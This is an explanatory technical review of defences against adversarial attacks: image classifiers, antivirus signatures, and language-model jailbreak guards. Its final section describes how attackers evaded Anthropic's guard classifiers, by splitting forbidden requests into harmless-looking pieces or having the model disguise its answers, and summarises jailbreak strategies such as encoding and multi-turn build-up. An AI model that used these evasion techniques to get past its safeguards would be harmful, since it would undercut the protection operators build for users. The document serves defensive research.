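The method relies on a theorem about a larger, unknown set T that contains S. With high probability, the loss under T exceeds the loss under S by at most a constant times V(T). The defender cannot measure V(T), so the method also requires that V(T) be small whenever V(S) is small. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that this holds between norms if h is linear and meets a further condition. They also measured 315 saved ResNet-18 models for each training norm, and V(T) never exceeded a fairly small multiple of V(S). Those measurements involved only l-infinity and l2 changes, so the theory does not explain why the method should work for bending or recolouring.

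In practice it does help with bending. For a ResNet-18 trained on l2 changes, accuracy against an attacker who could choose between l2 and StAdv, which bends the image, rose from 0.76% to 34.40%. Union accuracy over all the changes tested rose from 0.33% to 11.77%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The l-infinity model had a similar gain in union accuracy, from 2.48% to 12.59%, but its clean accuracy fell further, from 82.83% to 72.91%. On CIFAR-100, the gain for l-infinity was only about one point.

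### Results of the two methods on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. The union covers l-infinity, l2, StAdv and ReColor attacks, none of which the perceptual models were trained on. "LPIPS" is the strongest attack Laidlaw and colleagues devised under an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
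| l-infinity specialist | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| l2 specialist | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four types, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, limit 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| The same with variation penalty | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| Perceptual, limit 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
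| The same with variation penalty | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

With a limit of 1, perceptual training gave a higher union accuracy than training on all four types, in a quarter of the time. This is probably the best evidence that one model can handle types of change it has not seen. But the model is much less accurate than the l-infinity specialist, by 15 points on clean pictures and 20 points under l-infinity attacks. Using the smaller limit with the variation penalty looks like a better compromise, because it keeps most of the union accuracy and is less than two points below the l-infinity specialist on clean pictures.

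The model with 9.8% in the LPIPS column failed against a type of attack it had trained on. It was trained with a limit of 1 and tested with a limit of 0.5, so training allowed every change that the test did. But training used a faster version of the attack, which evidently missed many of the changes that the full version found. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the best perceptual model had a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attack types, compared with 12.3% for an l2 specialist. The perceptual model's accuracy was only 2.4% under the strongest LPIPS attack.

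The ranking also depends on which unseen attacks the test includes. Croce and Hein tried eight that none of their models had trained on, including patches, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Their E-AT model, trained only on l1 and l-infinity changes, had a union accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 8.0% for a perceptual model from Laidlaw and colleagues and 2.0% for an l-infinity specialist. E-AT and the perceptual model differed most on JPEG attacks, where E-AT scored 38.7% and the perceptual model 13.7%. In the twelve-attack test of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, where each model trained on one attack, the best union accuracy was 8.36%. If an attacker can choose which new type of change to use, any of these models is likely to fail on most pictures.

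### A case where geometry guarantees coverage

A defender can sometimes prove that a model resists changes measured in a norm it was not trained on. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity. If no change within either limit fools the model on a given picture, then any change that does fool it must exceed both. It must move at least one value by more than 8/255, and the total movement across all values must be more than 12.

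The smallest such change, measured by l2, moves one value by 8/255 and spreads the rest of the 12 evenly over the other 3,071 values. With ε₁ for the l1 limit, ε∞ for the l-infinity limit and d for the number of values, its size is

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1)) ≈ √(0.031² + 11.97² / 3,071) ≈ 0.22

Any l2 change smaller than this falls within one of the two original limits, so the model must resist it, whatever kind of network it is. But the usual l2 test allows changes of up to 0.5, so the guarantee covers less than half that distance.

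For a linear classifier, the convex-hull argument behind E-AT gives a larger radius:

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is 382.5, so α is 0.5 and the radius is about 0.61, slightly less than the 0.6178 that Croce and Hein print.

They also tested which of the two radii better predicts neural networks' robustness to l2 changes. They fine-tuned the same network with several pairs of limits, chosen so that the linear radius stayed almost constant while the guaranteed radius ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Robustness was similar for every pair, so the linear radius was the better predictor, although it guarantees nothing for neural networks.

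Even the smaller guarantee holds only if the model resists every l1 and l-infinity change within the limits. Adversarial training does not prove that it does, because testing shows only that the attacks tried have failed. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), where Croce and Hein first derived these formulas, describes a way to train networks with proofs of robustness for l1, l2 and l-infinity together. Croce and Hein later reported that the method works only for small networks and fairly small limits. The paper also shows that a proof of robustness in one norm gives no guarantee in the others.

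### An attacker who has studied the defence

Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that seemed to generalise well. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences and found that most added no robustness. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. No single method worked against every defence, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Warren He and colleagues had earlier used adaptive attacks to defeat ensembles of specialists.

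Diffusion purifiers are especially hard to test. Their random noise can change the label from one run to the next, and following an attack through all their steps takes a lot of computation. A test that handles either problem badly makes the purifier look stronger than it is. DiffPure's inventors measured 70.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that early results were too high and cites a re-evaluation that found 45.83%, a drop of about 24 points if both figures refer to the same test.

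According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the standard test AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it does not get accurate gradients through them, and a version of PGD that accounts for their randomness is more effective. The paper still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that readers can compare its results with those of adversarial training.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests one reason why purifiers remain vulnerable. It maps how they respond to small changes in an image and finds that they mostly weaken or redirect the attacker's changes. They rarely restore the original response. Some of the attacker's influence may therefore survive purification, and an attacker who knows how the purifier works can try to exploit what remains.

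*Keep It Real* (2025) reports the lowest recent figure, from an adaptive test of a nine-step diffusion purifier that the paper calls a weaker version of the defence. The test began with 64 pictures that the system classified correctly, and the attack had an l-infinity limit of 8/255. After 100 iterations, estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine pictures. With so few pictures, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. The purifier's randomness also causes some mistakes by itself, which makes the result hard to compare with those for other defences.

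### What this means for cost comparisons

A comparison that relies on fixed attacks may correctly measure the resources each defence needs but misjudge the protection it gives. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests did not take the purifiers into account, so the 1.7-point gap between their universal model and the specialists is little guide to how the two designs would compare against an attacker who targets them. Both could lose most of their accuracy, and one could lose more than the other.

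In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector trained on examples from two attack algorithms recognised examples from four others with 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy. That would save an operator four rounds of training if attackers kept using those algorithms. The attacks targeted only a ResNet-18 classifier, so the result does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

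A small error in measured robustness can change whether a diffusion purifier ranks above or below an adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet, DiffPure led the best adversarially trained version of one classifier by only three points. If a stronger test lowered DiffPure's score by more than that and left the classifier's score unchanged, DiffPure would be less robust while using far more computation per picture.

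Better testing is also expensive. The attack in *Keep It Real* ran on two A100 processors for two days, or about 1.5 processor-hours per picture. At that rate, testing 10,000 pictures, as in the earlier cost example, would take 15,000 processor-hours. Even at the V100 price of $2.55 an hour, this would cost about $38,000, compared with $51 to train the six small specialists. The systems are too different for an exact comparison, but re-testing could cost far more than training.

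Researchers usually save money by testing fewer images. Nguyen and colleagues used 512 for their adaptive tests, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points when accuracy is near 44%. Many differences between competing purifiers are no larger than that.

People have to design each adaptive test, so the amount of work may depend more on the number of different defence designs than on the number of models. Testers can probably reuse much of their work across six specialists with the same architecture, but they need a separate test for the rule that chooses between them. A single model keeps its design when it is updated, so its operator can reuse more of the earlier work.

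## How far the comparison with antivirus signatures holds

Antivirus companies have responded to new attacks for decades, and researchers cite their experience to support different designs. Zhang and colleagues use the comparison to argue for a single universal model, because an operator with specialised defenders would have to keep updating a "model database".

*Hoplite Antivirus for Adversarial Attacks* (Nikolakopoulos, Marinakis and colleagues, 2021) proposes copying the antivirus business model instead. A central provider would train robust networks, build several defences into each, retrain them regularly on new adversarial examples and notify customers of each new version. The provider would offer different networks for different uses, such as reading road signs, but would not train one for each attack. This is the updated-model design. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

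Nikolakopoulos and colleagues argue that the computation needed for training stops being a problem because only the provider has to train anything. Sharing does reduce the computation per customer. Training the larger robust CLIP took 576 processor-hours, or about 35 processor-minutes per customer if 1,000 customers share it. But customers could share six specialists just as easily, so sharing is no reason to prefer one design over another. The saving also depends on many customers needing the same network, and the proposal allows for custom ones.

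They also expect that hiding the software's internals will rule out attacks that need full access to the network. Their own survey of attacks describes a way around this. The attacker collects the network's outputs for many inputs, trains a substitute on them and attacks the substitute. A customer with a copy of the package could collect as many outputs as needed.

### How a signature database works

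A signature is a stored pattern by which antivirus software recognises a known piece or family of malware. ClamAV, a free antivirus program maintained by the technology company Cisco, documents the process in some detail:

1. A user submits a suspicious file, or Cisco gets it from another source. According to ClamAV's *Malware and False Positive Report FAQ*, automated systems handle the vast majority of submissions.
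2. An analyst or an automated system writes a signature. The simplest kind uses a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. One example in ClamAV's *File hash signatures* is 48c4533230e1ae1c118c741c0db19dfb:17387:test.exe, which consists of the hash, the file's size in bytes and a name. It stops matching as soon as one byte of the file changes.
3. To catch altered copies as well, the analyst can record a sequence of bytes that the copies share, or a rule that combines several such sequences.
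4. ClamAV's developers check that the new database loads in recent versions of the program. They also test it for false positives, which are harmless files that a signature wrongly matches.
5. Users' computers download the changes. A new version of the database usually comes out once or twice a day.

Antivirus signatures have to cover a very large number of files. AV-TEST's *Malware*, a statistics page from a German testing institute, lists over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, 7% more than the year before. Microsoft's (2026) figure of 4.7 million "net new malware file blocks" a day is much higher, probably because Microsoft counts differently.

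### Adding a signature and adding a model

A signature takes up much less space than a specialist model. In December 2020, ClamAV's database of the latest threats held more than 4 million hashes and 220,000 content-based signatures, which needed about 850 megabytes of memory, or roughly 200 bytes each (ClamAV, 2021). One ResNet-50 specialist of the kind Gong and colleagues trained takes about 94 megabytes, the same as about 470,000 signatures. Signature updates are also small because users download only the lines that have changed. For example, an update that removed 10,000 signatures was about 60 kilobytes.

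Updates to some defence models can also be small. The routing system of Wang, Wang and Qian trains 58,000 parameters, or about 230 kilobytes, for a new attack.

The more important difference is that a new signature leaves the old ones alone. A scanner blocks a file if any signature matches it. If Sᵢ is the set of files that signature i matches, a database of n signatures blocks every file in

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

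and adding Sₙ₊₁ can only make this set larger. The new signature may block a harmless file, but it cannot make the scanner miss malware that it caught before. Retraining a model carries no such guarantee, because of forgetting.

Keeping the old models and adding a new specialist does not restore the guarantee. A scanner only has to decide whether to block a file, but an image classifier has to give the right label. An added model can turn a correct label into a wrong one, as the undefended classifier did in Gong and colleagues' system.

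The comparison works better for defences that only block, such as detectors of attacked pictures or text-pattern rules against known jailbreaks. An operator can add detectors without weakening existing ones, but the false alarms accumulate. Six detectors that each flag 1% of clean pictures could together flag up to 6%. Hashes hardly have this problem, because the chance that a harmless file accidentally matches one of 4 million hashes of the length shown above is about 1 in 10³².

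Even tiny records become expensive in large enough numbers. ClamAV's servers sent out more than 9 petabytes in one month of 2021, largely because some users kept downloading the full database instead of just the changes. In November 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that the signature set had "grown without bound" since 2002 and that the cost of distributing it was rising significantly. The team decided to retire signatures that had stopped matching files in its own and its partners' data. In December, ClamAV (2025) reported that the two main files, which had totalled 225 megabytes in September, had shrunk to about half that size.

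ClamAV's team promises to restore a retired signature if the old malware returns. An operator could store and restore specialised defenders in the same way. This is harder with a single updated model, because its robustness to an old attack is spread through weights that also serve other purposes. The operator can go back to an earlier version, but then loses whatever the model has learned since.

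### Files, families and attack algorithms

An adversarial example corresponds to a single malicious file. An attack algorithm is more like a program that produces new malicious files on demand. PGD can produce a different altered picture every time it runs, even from the same original. A database of hashes would recognise only exact copies of pictures that somebody had already reported.

A specialised defender can handle attacked pictures it has never seen, often including those made by other attack algorithms, so it is more like a rule for a whole malware family than a signature for one file.

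Antivirus companies face hundreds of thousands of new files a day, but the "model database" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have had six entries. The large number of malware samples is therefore weak evidence that specialised defenders would take too many resources, though they may for other reasons.

Another difference is that password-stealing malware steals passwords whichever scanner is installed, and its signature stays correct when the scanner changes. But an image is adversarial only in relation to a particular classifier, so a stored collection of adversarial examples goes out of date once the operator retrains the classifier.

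Antivirus makers can look for code that malware needs in order to function. A worm, for example, must contain or fetch code for spreading. An attacked picture only has to change the classifier's output, and many different patterns of small changes can do that. Attacks that reuse one pattern are an exception, such as those using a universal adversarial perturbation, which works across many images. A defender could in principle store that perturbation and search for it much as a scanner searches for a sequence of bytes.

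### The wait for an update

Signatures and specialised defenders share a clear weakness, since neither can respond to an attack until somebody has discovered it. ClamAV usually takes at least 48 hours after a file is first submitted to publish a change. At the rate Kaspersky reports, about a million new malicious files appear in that time. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly, so a signature may arrive after the attackers have moved on to other files.

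Microsoft can update its detection logic several times a day, but an update protects only the computers that install it. In 2021, ClamAV's updater tested each new database by loading it into memory alongside the one in use. On a device with less than 2 gigabytes of free memory, the test could fail, and updates could then fail unnoticed for months.

For image classifiers, retraining may take only minutes or hours, but noticing the attack could take longer than it does with malware. A stolen password or an encrypted disk is a sign that something has happened, while a misclassified picture looks like any other mistake the classifier makes.

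A universal defender could avoid the wait for an update if it resisted new attacks from the start, but those tested so far often fail against attacks that change the input in a new way. Antivirus companies have also tried several ways to stop new threats without waiting for an update.

### What antivirus makers added to signatures

One early step was to write signatures that cover a whole family. Cisco Talos, the research group behind ClamAV's signatures, illustrates this with a worm called Godog, which tries to disable four antivirus products and then mails itself to a victim's contacts. Let patterns 0 to 3 match the code for disabling each product, and let pattern 4 match the code for mailing. The rule is

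(0 or 1 or 2 or 3) and 4

The combined rule matches every variant that disables only one product, whereas the older format needed a separate signature for each product.

ClamAV has moved steadily in this direction. Between October 2017 and December 2020, the number of content-based signatures in its daily database grew from about 4,000 to more than 220,000, while the number of hashes grew from 1.6 million to 4 million. In December 2020, there were still about 18 hashes for every content-based signature.

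Antivirus makers also developed methods that do not depend on a stored piece of known code. Microsoft describes several of them in its Defender product:

- Heuristic rules look for features similar to those of known malware, in order to catch modified versions.
- Emulation runs a file in a simulated environment, which exposes code that the attacker has compressed or disguised.
- Behaviour monitoring watches programs after they start and blocks certain sequences of actions.
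- Machine-learning models judge files from their contents, their descriptions or their behaviour.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes layers of machine-learning models and automation that the company used to detect malware sooner after its release. Its *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that one of these models succeeded against a new outbreak of Emotet, a known malware family. The model combined many decision trees and judged each file by the sequence of basic processor instructions the file executed under emulation. Both are Microsoft's accounts of its own successes, and they do not establish how much malware the models missed.

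Signatures are still in use. Bitdefender, another antivirus maker, argues in a sales document that relying only on the newest method would be a mistake, and that signatures, generic detection, heuristics and emulation all continue to improve. In November 2026, Microsoft was still issuing continual detection updates for use alongside its cloud-based models.

This history supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that a defence that recognises only previously recorded attacks cannot keep up with new ones. It gives less support to their conclusion that one model should replace the rest. Microsoft uses many models, including separate ones for PDF files, Office macros and several scripting languages, and uses another model to combine the results of some of them. The system looks more like a regularly updated collection of general and specialised defences than like any one of the three designs.

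The task is also easier for the scanner's specialist models than for those in the image experiments, because they are divided by file type, which the scanner can usually determine before it chooses a model. A file has to be a working PDF to attack a PDF reader, for example. An operator who divides defence models by perturbation type has no similar clue about which model to use.

Antivirus software saves computation by trying quick checks first. Microsoft's lightweight models return a result on the device within milliseconds, and the device queries the cloud service about anything unknown. Deep-learning models in the cloud may then take seconds to analyse the full contents of a suspicious file. An image classifier could use a diffusion purifier in a similar way. If a quick detector sent only 2% of pictures to DiffPure, the average purification time per ImageNet picture would fall from 17 seconds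 to about a third of a second.

That saving would be harder to get with pictures than with files. Many people have identical copies of the same programs, so a scanner can recognise a familiar file by its hash and skip further checks. Almost every photograph from a camera is new, so the quick detector would have to check each one. An adversarial image that fooled both the detector and the classifier would never reach the purifier.

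### Why Cohen's proof does not settle the question

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues mention this result as a reason for pessimism, but note that antivirus makers still managed to detect the vast majority of existing viruses.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a detector D could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. Somebody could then write a program P that does the following:

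1. P runs D on P's own code.
2. If the result is "virus", P stops and does nothing else.
3. If the result is "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.

For any virus detector D, someone can write a program P that runs D on itself and spreads only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies P as a virus, P never spreads, so D is wrong. D is also wrong if it classifies P as harmless, because P then spreads. No detector can therefore be right about every program.

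P can defeat D because P is a program, so it can run the detector and act on the result, which a picture cannot do. There are also only finitely many pictures of a given size. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different pictures. A table listing the label a person would give each one would be a perfect classifier. The table would be too large to build, but Cohen's argument does not rule it out.

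The same is true of checking a classifier for weaknesses. Under an l-infinity limit of 8/255, each value in a picture can take at most 17 levels, so there are at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions to test. A computer with enough time could settle the question by trying them all.

An adaptive attacker resembles P, the program in Cohen's proof, in one respect, since both study the defence before they act. But the attacker has to stay within a set of permitted changes, and the proof does not rule out a classifier that is right about every picture in that set. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is a closer equivalent because it limits what any classifier can achieve, though only on a particular kind of artificial data.

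Cohen's result also does not establish how often a detector must fail. The contradiction needs only one program, written to defeat one particular detector. A detector could be wrong about that program and still identify every virus ever released, which would be more than enough for most users.

### When an update or a general model fails

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, protects business computers. Besides new versions of the software, the company sends out small content updates in response to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), an update released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques made Windows crash.

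CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) attributes the crash to an update that supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20. The software then tried to read memory beyond the end of its data. Three earlier content updates had worked as expected in April. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the crash affected more than 8 million Windows systems. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

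Adding a signature to a scanner cannot erase the signatures for old malware, but a faulty update can still stop the scanner, or the whole computer, from working. An operator who adds specialised models or updates a single model runs the same risk with every release, but a universal model that never changes avoids it.

Releasing an update gradually limits the damage if the update is faulty, but makes some users wait longer for protection. Microsoft therefore treats its two kinds of update differently. Detection updates, which can go out several times a day, apply only to components that run outside the core of the operating system. Driver updates can affect the core, so they go through weeks of testing and then a staged release.

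General models can fail widely even without a faulty update. In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported a single weakness that let many known malicious programs get past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product. Evading one signature, by contrast, leaves the others working. Specialised image defenders can share weaknesses, so they may offer less of this protection than signatures do.

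## General and attack-specific safeguards for language models

Operators of language models face the same choice when they defend against jailbreaks. They can train one guard classifier to block forbidden content whichever jailbreak produced it, or add a new defence each time somebody finds a new jailbreak. Companies already run guards on live traffic, so measured running costs are available for these defences but not for most image defences.

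A jailbreak usually has to produce an answer that the attacker can read and use, so a guard can check the answer for dangerous instructions, whatever trick produced it. This also makes a guard's task easier in one respect than defending against attacked pictures, which offer no such clue.

The task is harder in another respect because prompts have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. A developer therefore cannot define the full set of permitted changes and train against the worst of them.

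### Guards trained on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a general design from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The developers turn the rules into guards as follows:

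1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes further attacks.
4. The developers train two guards on the results, together with a large stock of harmless text. One guard checks the prompt. The other rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

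The second and third steps use known jailbreaks, so the training depends partly on a list of attacks. But the rules determine what counts as harmful, and a developer can cover a new subject by rewriting the rules and generating new data.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation.

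An improved version reduced both problems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company article about the same work, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the guards. The guards increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

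The 4.4% figure comes from prompts written in advance. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the improved system for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one obtained answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated them on a live service.

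### Cutting the computation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers got past the 2025 design. They split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

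The remedy was an exchange classifier, a single guard that reads the answer together with the prompt. It replaced both older guards and used a larger model to check answers, so running it took about 50% more compute than running the two together.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost with a cascade. A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which decides what to block. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second check. It costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, so the average cost per exchange is

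1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

times the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. In total, the system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software explain much of that, since the new second-stage classifier was already three times cheaper by itself.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

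z = W·ψ + b

where ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned. The guarded model computes ψ anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, it takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

Each label covers a whole exchange, which complicates training the probe. Two conversations can begin identically and only one turn harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens, so that one misleading word doesn't trigger a flag.

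In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system scores that traffic with a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). The table compares the four systems. "Weaknesses" are attack strategies that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

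| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Weaknesses found | Traffic flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, two guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The published figure is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. The final system uses about 29 times less than the previous generation. If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

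The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The differences between the three newer systems are even smaller. The guarded model and the test questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Bounty hunters had found none for the cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

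The probe also makes the guard less general, because it reads the activations of a particular model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company with several models probably needs a probe for each, though the models could share the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what it costs to train either part.

### False alarms as a running cost

False alarms are the counterpart of a robust classifier's extra mistakes on clean pictures, and each one leaves an ordinary user without an answer.

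The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, which may include real attacks. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.05%.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was a rise in refusals, measured on an earlier system and earlier traffic. Compared with the last-generation system in the 2026 comparison, which flagged 0.073% of queries, the drop is about a third. The final system flags about 140 more queries per million than the cascade did, but uses an eighth of the computation.

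If answering a query costs one cent, a million queries cost $10,000. The 2025 guards then add $2,370 in computation, along with 3,800 refusals. The refusals cost more than the computation if each one costs the company over 62 cents in lost business or complaints. The 2026 system adds about $100 in computation and at most 500 false alarms, which lowers the threshold to 20 cents, so the false alarms could easily cost more than the computation.

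An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may get many more refusals than other users.

### Learning from one example of each jailbreak

The alternative closest to antivirus signatures is to wait for a jailbreak and then block others like it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this approach with six jailbreak strategies. Some reworded or encoded the request, some hid it inside another task, and others led up to it over several messages. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared an altered version, such as one with a different encoding, to represent an attacker who adapts.

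The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants of each example, with the same approach but different forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues used the variants in five defences:

- Text patterns. A language model writes a pattern for each jailbreak and tests it on harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern.
- A fine-tuned guard. The variants and an equal number of harmless prompts serve as extra training data for Llama Guard 2, an existing guard classifier with 8 billion parameters.
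- A simple classifier that works on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of prompts.
- The same guard without extra training, which instead sees the five most similar known jailbreaks beside each new prompt.
- A reminder about safety, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt.

Averaged over three language models, the fine-tuned guard reduced the success of the known strategies by 99.6% and of the altered ones by 93.6%. The text patterns reduced the success of the known strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the guard did. A pattern depends on the wording of an attack, as a signature depends on the bytes of a file. The fine-tuned guard also raised refusals of harmless prompts less than any other defence.

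Without the generated variants, attacks succeeded against the guard about 12% of the time over both sets, compared with 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. For the text patterns, the variants only halved the success rate.

Peng and colleagues updated the guard in one pass over about 12,000 prompts, in batches of 32. This took only roughly 375 training steps, which changed a small set of added weights. They give no training times or prices. They also trained the guard on all six strategies together, so the test does not show whether it would forget earlier strategies if it learned them one at a time.

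Repairing a guard quickly is enough only if each failure does little harm. An operator who repairs the guard in a day prevents most of the damage if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but the repair comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

### Ten jailbreaks in turn

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested repeated updates on a much smaller guard, built from the 137-million-parameter language model GPT-2. The guard looks for prompts unlike those in its training data by measuring

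d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the guard's internal summary of the prompt, μ is the average summary for safe or unsafe training prompts, and Σ describes how the summaries vary. If d is large for both averages, the system treats the prompt as new and trains a small set of added weights on it.

In the main test, the guard started afresh for each of ten jailbreaks. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates and a maximum of 38, each using a single prompt. Each update took 0.60 seconds and used 1.3 gigabytes of memory, so reaching that rate took a median of 1.2 seconds of training and a maximum of about 23. Checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard.

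Yang and colleagues then updated one guard on all ten jailbreaks, one after another. It detected every test prompt for each jailbreak. When training on each jailbreak stopped once detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average. They conclude that the guard can still detect earlier jailbreaks after later updates. But they tested it on each jailbreak only immediately after the update for that jailbreak, so the experiment does not show whether it could still detect the first one after the tenth update.

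They did test how well it still performed its original task, separating safe from unsafe prompts in plain language. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was about 85% after updates to the added weights and 80% after updates to all the weights.

False alarms could make this method much more expensive than the training times suggest. The reported precision implies that the system marked about 33 of 954 plain-language prompts (3.5%) as new. In the experiment, the guard trained only on real jailbreaks. On a live service, somebody would have to check the marked prompts first, or the guard might learn to block harmless but unusual requests. At the same rate, a service receiving a million prompts a day would have about 35,000 to check.

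### Memories outside the model

Some newer systems keep the guard's weights fixed and store what they learn in a separate memory. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, EvoSafety. It has a library of attack skills for generating training attacks and a memory of past attack prompts for the defender. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the two most similar attacks in the memory and gives them to a 3-billion-parameter guard. The operator can update the defence by adding a prompt to the memory.

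When tested on an attack method absent from its training, EvoSafety's guard caught 98.1% to 99.5% of the prompts that had worked against three language models. Qwen3Guard, a guard with 8 billion parameters, caught 61.3% to 86.8%. Adding new attack prompts to the memory raised EvoSafety's catch rate to 99.9% to 100%. This small gain may partly reflect prompts that were in both the memory and the test.

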